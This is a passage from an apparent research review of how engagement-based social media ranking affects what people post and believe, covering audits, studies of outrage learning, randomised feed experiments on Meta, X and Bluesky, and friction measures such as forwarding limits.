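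Data from real users also suggest that TikTok adapts quickly. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites a study of 347 people who donated their TikTok histories, in which engagement soon narrowed what they saw, especially when they followed accounts or liked videos. *AutoLike* (2025) describes an analysis of real TikTok data that classed 30% to 50% of videos as personalised, and again likes and follows had the most influence. Real histories show how people behave, but they are less useful for isolating the effect of a like, because someone who likes many cooking videos may also search for recipes.

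Two audits from 2026 have designs that an analyst could adapt. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) has each scripted account watch 25 videos on a topic, wait a day, and then use the feed for an hour a day over 15 days. This design is suited to measuring slow drift, but the day's wait hides any change that happens within hours.

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) compares two ways of rejecting a topic. Some accounts press "Not Interested" while others skip the videos, and a later phase checks whether the topic comes back once an account stops rejecting it. Pressing the button usually takes more thought than skipping, so a feed that responded more to skips would be giving more weight to the hastier signal.

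These audits measured how TikTok adapts at the speed TikTok has chosen. None of them varied the lag, so they can't show whether slower updates would have produced a better feed. Their timings also may not apply to YouTube or Instagram, where searches and followed accounts may matter more.

An outsider could instead vary the pace of reactions. One set of accounts might react to 50 videos in an hour while another reacts to the same 50 over five days. If the first set's feeds narrowed more, that would suggest that bursts of activity have extra influence, though the platform's lag between a reaction and its effect on the ranking would be the same for both. Varying that lag requires control over when reactions start to affect the ranking. The platform could do this, as could researchers whose software reorders the feed in the user's browser.

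## Checking whether people learn to post what gets quick reactions

In the loop described so far, people react to posts and the ranking changes what the feed shows. In a second loop, the people who write the posts see how many likes and shares they get and adjust what they write next. Suppose that by lunchtime the one-liner about the closed street has 300 likes and the nine-paragraph post has four. Next week, the person who wrote the long post may try a one-liner too. Hot takes would then become more common even if the ranking never changed, and even in a chronological feed.

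The speed of reactions could also affect what people learn to post. In the earlier timing example, an author who checked after ten minutes would conclude that the hot take did better, while one who checked the next morning would conclude the opposite. None of the studies below compares fast likes with slow ones, so they can show whether people learn from likes but not whether they learn more from quick ones.

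### Learning to express outrage

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, looked for this kind of learning in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court in 2018. The others, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane in 2017.

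The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage. They defined outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral wrong, together with blaming someone or wanting them punished. The classifier agreed with the human labels about 75% of the time.

They then tested whether extra likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage the next day a person tweeted. Their analysis allowed for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week, and how much feedback their other tweets received. When feedback on outrage doubled, outrage on the next day they tweeted rose by 2% to 3%.

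That is a small effect. Someone who posts one outraged tweet a day, and whose feedback stays doubled, would post one extra every five to seven weeks. Brady and colleagues argue that such effects can add up over time and across a network, but they did not measure whether they do. They also found that people with longer histories on Twitter responded less, and these people may have done most of their learning before the study began.

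Users whose networks were more ideologically extreme expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, but responded less to feedback. Perhaps they didn't need likes to learn that outrage was normal because they could see it in their feeds. The researchers call this norm learning. It is also possible that outraged people choose extreme networks.

To test cause and effect, the team ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants joined a simulated Twitter network and scrolled through 12 tweets, three-quarters of which expressed outrage for one group and none for the other. Participants then chose 30 times whether to repost an outraged tweet or a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice earned.

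In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more often over time. The feeds also affected people's first choice, before any likes arrived. Those who had scrolled through outrage favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while the others leaned towards the neutral one.

In the second experiment, each group earned more likes for the kind of tweet that was normal in its network, and people in the neutral network learned to choose neutral tweets. This is encouraging for anyone redesigning a feed, because it means people can learn restraint as well as outrage from feedback.

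The experiments made learning easy, though. The researchers told participants to work out what the network liked, offered them bonuses for likes and gave them ready-made tweets to choose from. The results show that people can learn what a network rewards, but not how often they try to. The results are also about outrage, which only some hot takes express.

### Learning when to post

Another line of research models the timing of posts. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, adapted a theory of how animals in a laboratory press a lever for food. Someone who posts in quick succession has to put in more effort, and someone who waits misses out on likes. In a simple form of this trade-off, with t as the gap between posts:

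cost of a gap = effort / t + (rate of likes × t)

The best gap between posts, t, is the square root of the ratio of effort to the rate of likes. If likes come in four times as fast, the best gap is half as long. People don't know the rate in advance, so in the model they revise their estimate of it, and their pace, after every post.

Lindström and colleagues fitted their learning model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. On Instagram, the time between a person's posts was about 18% shorter, a difference of roughly eight hours, when their estimated rate of likes was high rather than low. On the forums it was 8% to 18% shorter. The model fitted the data better than one without learning for about 70% of Instagram users, but one group of people across the sites barely responded to likes.

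In an experiment, 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Halfway through, the researchers raised or lowered the number of likes each post received. People waited about 11% longer between posts when likes were scarce, so likes can affect how quickly people post.

This model predicts when people will post but not what they will write. It could predict a switch to hot takes only if it assumed that people estimate separately how many likes each kind of post brings. The outrage experiments suggest that people can do this.

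### Replications and failures

Later work supports a weaker version of the timing account. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models using data from 2,696 Twitter users, including a preregistered second sample. A mixture of reward learning and habit fitted best, and it also beat the 2021 model. People posted sooner after getting more likes than expected, but those who posted most often relied more on habit. If frequent posters supply much of a feed, hiding like counts might change its content only slowly.

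Younger people relied less on habit. *Adolescents are more sensitive to social media feedback*, a summary on the mental-health research site National Elf Service, describes a similar meme experiment with 92 adolescents and 102 adults, and the results also suggest this.

Studies have not consistently replicated the basic link between likes and posting. Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, tested whether more likes per post on one day predicted more posts the next. The last column shows how many standard deviations posting rose for each standard deviation increase in likes.

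| Twitter users | Number | Effect of the previous day's likes |
|---|---|---|
| Found through their public tweets | 6,046 | 0.030 |
| Recruited through Twitter advertisements | 601 | 0.006 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Recruited through a crowdsourcing site | 1,089 | −0.017 |

In the third group, more likes went with slightly less posting. Mirea and colleagues found that likes tended not to encourage posting among people who received few likes, which may explain the reversal. Their main finding, that likes were more strongly linked to posting in people with depression, held in all three groups.

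Results on what people post are just as mixed. In *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, Markowitz and Taylor (2025) analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. Upvotes on a hateful post predicted less hate in the user's next post but more in their posts the following week. Markowitz and Taylor suggest that people may post again before they have seen all the approval. That could explain why the increase was delayed, but not why there was a decrease first.

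Markowitz and Taylor also review earlier tests. On Gab, a similar network, likes on hateful posts did not predict how toxic the author's later posts were. A study of anti-Muslim and anti-Jewish posts on X, however, found that likes led to more hate. Among 1.2 million tweets by American politicians, the uncivil ones earned more likes, and the politicians then became more uncivil.

People seem to learn less reliably from disapproval than from approval. Brady and colleagues found that unexpectedly high feedback predicted more outrage in both of their Twitter samples, but unexpectedly low feedback had no consistent effect. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a null result for public correction by other users, a harsher kind of feedback.

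### How publishers and parties responded to Facebook

Professional posters have more at stake than most users, and some told Facebook that its 2018 formula had changed what they published. Hagey and Horwitz describe an email from BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals and self-care spread poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018.

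Political parties made similar complaints. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the new formula. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but "you use what works". The article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) also quotes a finding that positive posts and policy posts had lost much of their engagement.

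Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That may be true, but a political party can still change its tone in response to a ranking formula. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, addressed the complaint more directly, saying that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that Facebook had a team working to limit this.

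The parties' accounts are direct evidence of a motive, but weak evidence of how much their posts changed. The 80% figure is one unnamed party's estimate, and parties may prefer to blame Facebook rather than themselves. A researcher could check by labelling a party's posts on Facebook and on another platform as positive or negative, from before and after January 2018. If only the Facebook posts turned negative, the formula would be a more likely cause than a change in the party's strategy.

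### Telling the two loops apart

If hot takes are filling a feed, people may be writing more of them, or the feed may be showing each one to more people. An analyst can separate these changes by counting posts and views:

hot-take views / other views = (hot takes / other posts) × (views per hot take / views per other post)

Here is an invented example:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Hot takes posted | 100 | 200 |
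| Other posts | 900 | 900 |
| Views per hot take | 400 | 600 |
| Views per other post | 200 | 200 |
| Hot takes' share of all views | 18% | 40% |

The ratio of views of hot takes to views of other posts tripled. The extra writing alone would have doubled it, and the extra exposure multiplied it by another 1.5.

This shows where the change happened but not why. Authors may have written more hot takes because each one was reaching more people, which is the reason the Polish party gave for its own change. If views per hot take jump on the day of a ranking change and the number of hot takes climbs over the following weeks, authors are probably responding to the ranking. If the number climbs while views per post stay flat, something else is probably the cause, perhaps what authors have learned from likes.

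The analyst also needs likes per view, because a post can get twice as many likes by reaching twice as many people. Brady and colleagues counted total likes and shares, so some of the reward they measured may have come from Twitter's ranking showing certain posts to more people.

A study of what people learn to post has to include posts that hardly anyone saw. In *From Detection to Characterization*, Qi, Ito and colleagues (2026) classified 6.4% of 17.4 million Japanese posts on X as ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger). But they drew the posts from records of reposts, so 6.4% is the share among posts that spread, not among everything people wrote.

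Sharing should be analysed in the same way as writing. In an experiment described in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users whose feeds changed saw and shared fewer toxic posts, but shared a higher proportion of the ones they saw. Total shares alone would not have shown this higher proportion.

Several other things can look like learning:

- **News events.** Insults and threats on Spanish political Facebook pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. Facebook changed its formula during those months, so the figure can't separate the two causes. Brady and colleagues checked that their result survived an adjustment for events on particular days. But a scandal that matters mainly to one user's circle could still bring her likes today and give her more to be angry about tomorrow.
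- **Departures.** Suppose 50 moderate authors write one hot take in every ten posts and 50 combative ones write five. If everyone posts equally often, 30% of posts are hot takes. If half the moderates leave, the figure rises to 37%, although nobody has changed how they write. Following the same authors over time avoids this error.
- **Changing audiences.** An author who becomes angrier for other reasons may attract angrier followers, who then like the angry posts. The likes would be a result of the change and not its cause.
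- **Imitation.** People copy what they see, so a ranking can change what they write without anyone liking their posts. The analyst should record what each author saw before writing.

A platform could deal with most of these problems by running an experiment. It could find authors who have recently posted both a hot take and a reasoned post, pick one of the two at random, and show it to a few thousand extra people. It would leave the authors' own feeds unchanged and count the hot takes they wrote over the next month. To test whether the speed of feedback matters, it could tell half the authors about their new likes immediately and the other half the next morning. Brady and colleagues warn that manipulating moral and political behaviour on a real network raises ethical problems, and suggest recruiting volunteers who agree to have their feedback altered.

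## Measuring what an engagement-ranked feed does to its readers

A feed can affect people who never post anything. It might make a reader angrier, shift her opinions, or persuade her that her neighbours are more hostile than they are. The audits by Milli and by Epstein and colleagues compared what feeds showed with what users wanted or valued, so they can't reveal these effects. To find them, researchers have to change people's feeds and see what happens.

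### Assigning feeds at random

Comparing people who already use different feeds doesn't show what the feeds do to them, because the people differ in other ways too. When Gauthier and colleagues surveyed American X users in 2023, the 24% on the chronological feed were older than the rest and more likely to have a degree and to use X for hard news. If readers are randomly assigned to feeds, the groups should be alike in everything else, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the feeds.

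A platform can run such an experiment on its own servers, which covers phones as well as computers. Researchers without that access can pay people to use a setting the platform already offers, or build a feed on Bluesky, a small network similar to X that allows custom feeds. They can also ask people to install a browser extension that intercepts posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server, which reorders them. An extension doesn't need the company's permission, but it misses whatever people read on their phones.

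Many of these experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own political party and about the other one. Researchers usually ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Switching the ranking off at Meta

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. Princeton's school of public affairs reports that about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

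*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) found that people on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. The study detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The changes in content may have partly cancelled out, since a feed with fewer insults and more politics could move people's feelings in either direction.

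In a companion experiment, the team removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Reshares had been a source of political news, but removing them had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions either. Resharing takes one tap, so this is the closest the project came to testing quick reactions, but the experiment removed every reshare, including those people had thought about first.

Researchers still dispute how much these null results show. Around the election, Meta had temporarily changed its ranking to try to limit misinformation and unrest. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, critics argued that the ranked feed was therefore cleaner than usual. People were still randomly assigned to feeds, but the changes affected what the experiment compared. It may have understated the harm done by Facebook's ordinary ranking and overstated how much untrustworthy content a chronological feed adds.

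Researchers who work without the company still face this problem. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can change its algorithm during any study without the researchers knowing.

### Switching the ranking on at X

The Meta experiment also tested only the switch from a ranked feed to a chronological one. Its participants had already been using ranked feeds, and any effect of those feeds might have outlasted the switch. Gauthier and colleagues could test switches in both directions because X let users choose their feed. They paid people to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 who finished, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed before the study and about 3,760 the ranked one.

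The table gives the effect of switching, in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
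| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are. For example, 41% of those who switched to the ranked feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off is probably real. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching it on moved opinion by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Switching it off moved opinion by 0.02 in the same direction, whereas undoing the effect would have moved it the other way. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 200.

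Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. X's ranking showed users more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they had returned to the chronological setting. The researchers found that, at the end of the study, these people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

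This matters for any remedy that turns ranking off, including laws that require platforms to offer a feed without profiling. If the ranked feed has already changed whom Ana follows, her chronological feed will still reflect some of its influence. A redesign might also have to help her review the accounts she follows.

The explanation isn't certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently to a change for reasons the survey didn't measure. The shift in opinion also seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. A ranking that favoured the left, or neither side, might have had quite different effects.

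### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes so much at once that it's hard to know which change matters. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved only posts expressing partisan animosity in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a browser extension to run a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign.

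The team's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts down in one group's feeds and added flagged posts from other participants' feeds to another group's. Each experiment had its own control group.

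| Compared with the control group | Flagged posts pushed down (727 people) | Flagged posts added (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

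All the ratings run from 0 to 100. The change in anger appeared only when people answered questions while scrolling. When they looked back over the week, the groups reported similar emotions. Hostile posts therefore seem to have made people angry briefly, but the small change in how they felt about the other party was still measurable the day after the experiment ended.

Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Northeastern Global News quotes Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, as stressing that they removed no posts. People in the first group could still reach the flagged posts by scrolling far enough.

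The sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-point increase runs from 0.2 to 4.1. Warmth also changed by about the same amount in both groups, even though the number of flagged posts they saw changed by very different amounts. People saw about 17 flagged posts a day on average in the first three days, so the first group would have seen about 15 fewer a day and the second about 4 more. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because they matched the reader's own politics, or the similarity may be due to chance.

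The preprint compares the change with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. This comparison only gives a sense of scale. Nobody checked whether the effect of a week of milder posts lasted.

The researchers found no significant change in how often people liked or reshared posts. But people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of posts, compared with 5.0% in their control group. The experiment was too small to rule out a real drop of that size, which would worry a platform.

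### Building a feed on Bluesky

William Brady, who led the earlier study of outrage on Twitter, and his colleagues controlled the whole ranking instead of editing a company's. Their *Nature* paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), came out with the reviewers' reports and the team's replies. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election:

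- an engagement-based feed, which drew on each user's past reactions and on what was popular with others;
- a chronological feed;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which started from the engagement-based ranking, then lowered political posts that were likely to be toxic or came from people who post more than five times a day, and raised constructive ones.

The engagement-based feed showed people roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Northwestern's business school, gives a figure of 57.3% for political posts alone after the election.

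The engagement-based feed also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. They misjudged how acceptable their network found toxic posts, too, although the two university accounts differ on the direction. Kellogg Insight reports that people underestimated others' tolerance of toxicity, perhaps because toxic posts so often attract a visible backlash. A quotation from Brady in the university's release implies that they overestimated it. The Kellogg version is more likely to be right, because Brady had predicted that seeing more toxicity would make it seem more acceptable, and the release describes the result as unexpected.

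The team found no significant effect on what people liked, shared or posted. When a reviewer asked how large an effect the data could exclude, the team said that for most kinds of content it could rule out only a fall in engagement of more than about 50% to 70%, or a rise of more than about 100% to 175%. The experiment would not have detected a feed that made people 30% more likely to share outrage, so its result doesn't rule out a substantial change in behaviour.

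The diversified feed showed fewer toxic and outraged posts than the engagement-based feed, and after the election people said they enjoyed Bluesky more with it. They logged in about as often with either feed. Kellogg Insight describes the fall in toxicity as a by-product of quieting extreme users, but the published design explicitly ranks toxic posts lower, which directly caused some of the fall.

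The diversified feed showed people slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-based feed did, although it was supposed to favour them. The team found that about 10% of the posts its software labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, and engagement-based ranking promoted those. Very frequent posters also wrote more than their share of constructive posts, and the diversified feed ranked all their political posts lower. Because one ranking rule can undo another, a designer who combines several goals should check which posts the feed ends up showing.

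### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a competition for researchers to design better rankings. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report what happened when they tested three winning entries and two rankings of their own. Their browser extension changed the feeds of people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants each got the platform's usual ranking or one of these:

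- posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning moved up;
- the same, with insults, identity attacks and moral outrage moved down;
- political posts replaced by ones that defy stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- political posts replaced by ones that an AI model expected people in both parties to value;
- news added from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

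Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feeling thermometer ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points, as they felt a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own. The second ranking and the added news had the clearest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations.

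These effects are very small, and the pooled one only just passes the usual test of significance. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect, at least one of ten independent outcomes would still pass that test about 40% of the time. But the estimates for all five rankings are in the same direction, and the narrowing is similar to the change in warmth that Piccardi and colleagues found. The result is plausible, but basing a policy on the exact figure would be unwise.

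People spent about 19 seconds a day longer on X, but 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit. The project's announcement, titled *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, is therefore accurate about engagement only on X. People also rated their recent experiences on social media slightly worse, mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

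Recruiting people for such a study is slow and selective. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* estimated that of every 1,000 people who started the screening survey, 60 installed the extension and 30 kept it installed and finished the first survey. By then the project had screened more than 250,000 people, at a cost of $60 to $65 per participant. Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other, but not with the people who declined to let researchers record their feeds.

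### Why the findings differ

| Experiment | What changed | Time on the changed feed | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Ranking switched off | Up to three months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Ranking switched on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved | Seven days | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points cooler towards the other party |
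| Stray and colleagues, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | Up to six months | Gap between the parties 1.5 points narrower |

The two experiments that found an effect changed feeds based on what the posts contained. The two that found no effect switched between ranked and chronological feeds, which changes the amount of news, entertainment, politics and hostility all at once. The other changes could easily hide a small effect of the hostile posts.

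The shortest experiment found the largest effects. Piccardi and colleagues chose people whose feeds contained politics and told them to use X only through the web, where the extension worked. Stray and colleagues' treatment lasted much longer but probably reached a smaller part of what each person read, because it couldn't change what participants saw on phones, where most people use social media.

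On X, people's opinions about current issues changed, but their party loyalty didn't. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. A study that measured only affective polarisation would have concluded that X's ranking had no political effect.

A null result on one platform is weak evidence about another because platforms differ. X's ranking in 2023 favoured conservative posts, Bluesky's users lean left, and Facebook's feed contains more posts from family and friends.

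**Sample size.** A common rule of thumb gives the number of people an experiment needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

people per group = 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires 1,600 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.03 requires almost 18,000. Asking everyone the same question before and after the experiment reduces the number needed. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, detecting the smaller effect requires about 6,400 people per group. The Bluesky experiment had fewer than 700 per group, so it could easily have missed an effect on attitudes of this kind as large as any that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found.

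All these experiments changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's alone. Suppose Ana's extension hides the one-liner about the street closure. Her neighbours still see it and reply to it, it still gets 300 likes, and whoever wrote the traffic post still learns that long posts fail. The experiments therefore measure how a changed feed affects individual readers on an otherwise unchanged platform, not what would happen if a redesign changed the platform for everyone.

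Stray and colleagues expect a full redesign to have a larger effect, because less polarised users would share less polarising posts and authors would adapt to the new ranking. The first of these changes is doubtful, because the Bluesky team found no change in what people shared, though they couldn't rule out a moderate one. Authors might also adapt by learning to write attacks that the software doesn't recognise. A platform could test this prediction by randomly assigning whole communities, such as towns or clusters of people who mostly follow each other, so that readers and authors change feeds together.

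### Which results bear on haste

None of these experiments compared feeds trained on hasty reactions with feeds trained on more considered ones, or varied how soon a feed responded to reactions. The comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds at Meta, X and Bluesky come closest to testing the whole feedback loop, because a chronological feed doesn't use reactions to rank posts. But switching feeds changes the ranking signals, the delay in responding to them and the supply of posts from strangers all at once, so these comparisons can't separate their effects.

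The experiment with hostile posts on X is evidence about hostile political content, not about haste, because hostility and haste often occur separately. The extension reordered posts after X had chosen them, and X went on learning from the same reactions as before. Piccardi and colleagues also found that the flagged posts got no more engagement than other political posts.

Two results bear more directly on the contrast between hot takes and reasoned posts. One is from the first ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which moved up posts that showed reasoning and curiosity. On its own, this ranking did not significantly reduce polarisation, but its effect was not detectably different from that of the version that moved outrage down. Polarisation may also be the wrong outcome to measure for this question, because someone who reads more reasoned posts might understand the street closure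 better without liking the other party any more.

The other result concerns people's beliefs. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 500 people reacted to short argumentative posts on political and social topics. The researchers then used different algorithms to build feeds from those posts, and recorded the beliefs of about 1,000 other people before and after they read one of the feeds. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, an article from the lead author's university, the University of Copenhagen, reports that ranking by engagement gives people content they find appealing but may harm how they form beliefs, and that other algorithms can do better. The experiment tests whether the posts people react to are the ones that help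 them judge an issue, which is close to the concern about haste. But the researchers collected the reactions once, in advance, so the experiment has no feedback loop and can't show whether speed matters.

Researchers who control a feed, as Brady's team did on Bluesky, could separate haste from speed with four groups:

| | Ranking updates within minutes | Ranking updates once a day |
|---|---|---|
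| Learns from likes and replies | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Learns from answers to "Was this worth your time?" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of hastier signals, and comparing the columns would show the effect of a faster loop. Each group's ranking would have to learn only from that group's members, or the groups would influence one another. By the rule of thumb above, 3,200 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations in either comparison, because each uses everyone. Testing whether haste does more damage in a fast loop than in a slow one would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

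## Adding delay and limits to reacting and resharing

Friction is a design feature that makes an action slower or harder. A platform can use it to make people pause before they react to a post, or to slow the post's spread after they react. Most tests of friction have involved false or abusive posts, so its effect on hot takes is less certain.

### Before people post or reply

Frischmann and Benesch argue in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (2023) that regulation should require more friction, and they mention a time delay before publication as a simple example. An hour's delay would give an angry author time to think again. But if every post were delayed by an hour, the one-liner would still collect its reactions before the traffic post did.

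Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, made some posts harder to write instead of delaying them. In 2016 it tried to reduce racial profiling in reports of "suspicious persons" by replacing a blank text box with a series of questions. Anyone who described a person's appearance had to give details such as hair and clothing, and couldn't continue if they had entered only a race. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026), a review of friction on social media, cites the company's finding that profiling fell by 75%, while the number of people abandoning a report rose by 50%.

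Abandoned reports probably explain only part of that fall. If the share of people who gave up rose from 20% to 30%, completed reports would fall by only an eighth. Most of the change must then have come from what people wrote, though the form blocked some of the worst reports outright. Nextdoor never published the study, but Garland and colleagues checked the account with former employees.

In a randomised trial of a lighter measure, Twitter prompted people to reconsider draft replies that contained potentially offensive language. Many people edited or abandoned their replies, and offensive content decreased. The prompt may have less effect on the recommender's training data, because only abandoned replies are left out of it. If Ana tones down her reply to the one-liner and then sends it, the platform still records a reply and may still show her more posts like it.

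### Before people scroll on or share

Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024), in *Design Frictions on Social Media*, had 30 people use both an infinite scroll and a version that made them react to each post before they could see more. People later recognised significantly more of the posts when they had to react, but most found the design frustrating. The design could also backfire in a feed that learns from reactions, because people may tap whatever is quickest to get past a post. A platform that tried this should keep the forced reactions out of its training data.

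Twitter also asked people to open an article before resharing it, to discourage them from reacting to the headline alone. Garland and colleagues write that little is known about whether such prompts work. People can open an article, glance at it and share it anyway. The platform then records both a click and a share, which it may treat as a sign of especially strong interest. The prompt also doesn't slow the resharing of hasty opinions that contain no link.

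In another test, Twitter replaced the one-tap retweet with a "quote tweet", which asked people to add a comment. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, describe its success as limited. In X's August 2026 ranking code, a predicted quote adds five times as much to a post's score as a predicted repost. If X tried this again, turning reposts into quotes could therefore increase a post's reach even if fewer people shared it.

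### Whether a pause changes people's judgement

There is some evidence that time pressure makes people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Jahn and colleagues cite an experiment in which rushed participants were less accurate, but no more or less likely overall to call headlines true.

Other experiments gave people something to think about:

- People who first had to explain what made a headline true or false were less willing to share false ones than a control group was.
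- People who rated the accuracy of one headline before scrolling through an artificial feed went on to share higher-quality content.
- People who read guidelines for evaluating news, or just reflected on why such guidelines matter, were less likely to trust, like or share false posts about climate change.

These results support prompts, but they don't show that a pause alone is enough. Explaining a headline takes time, but it also directs attention to whether the headline is true. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need a third group that waited equally long with nothing to do. If that group shared as many false headlines as people who didn't wait, a countdown before the share button would delay people without reducing how many false headlines they share.

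Accuracy prompts are poorly suited to hot takes that nobody could fact-check, such as an opinion about the best album of the decade. Users might instead be asked whether the post gives a reason for its opinion, but that prompt would need its own test.

### Limits on forwarding

Once people have decided to share something, a platform can limit how far each share goes. WhatsApp did this after false messages contributed to unrest and lynchings, particularly in India. It restricted people to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, and announced a further limit in April 2020. WhatsApp reported that "highly forwarded" messages fell 70% worldwide after it introduced a new limit, as quoted in Social Media Today.

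That figure shows the limit reduced what it was designed to reduce. It doesn't measure how many of the lost messages were false, or how many people got around the limit by copying the text into a new message. WhatsApp messages also spread from person to person without a ranked feed, so the result is evidence about slowing a network rather than correcting a recommender.

Small limits can have large effects because sharing compounds. Suppose 100 people share a hot take, each share leads to 1.5 more on average, and the chain runs for ten further steps. A reasoned post also starts with 100 shares, but each of those leads to only 1.1 more. Now add friction that stops one share in ten at each step after the first:

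| | Total shares without friction | Total shares with friction | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot take | 17,100 | 7,470 | 56% |
| Reasoned post | 1,850 | 1,050 | 44% |

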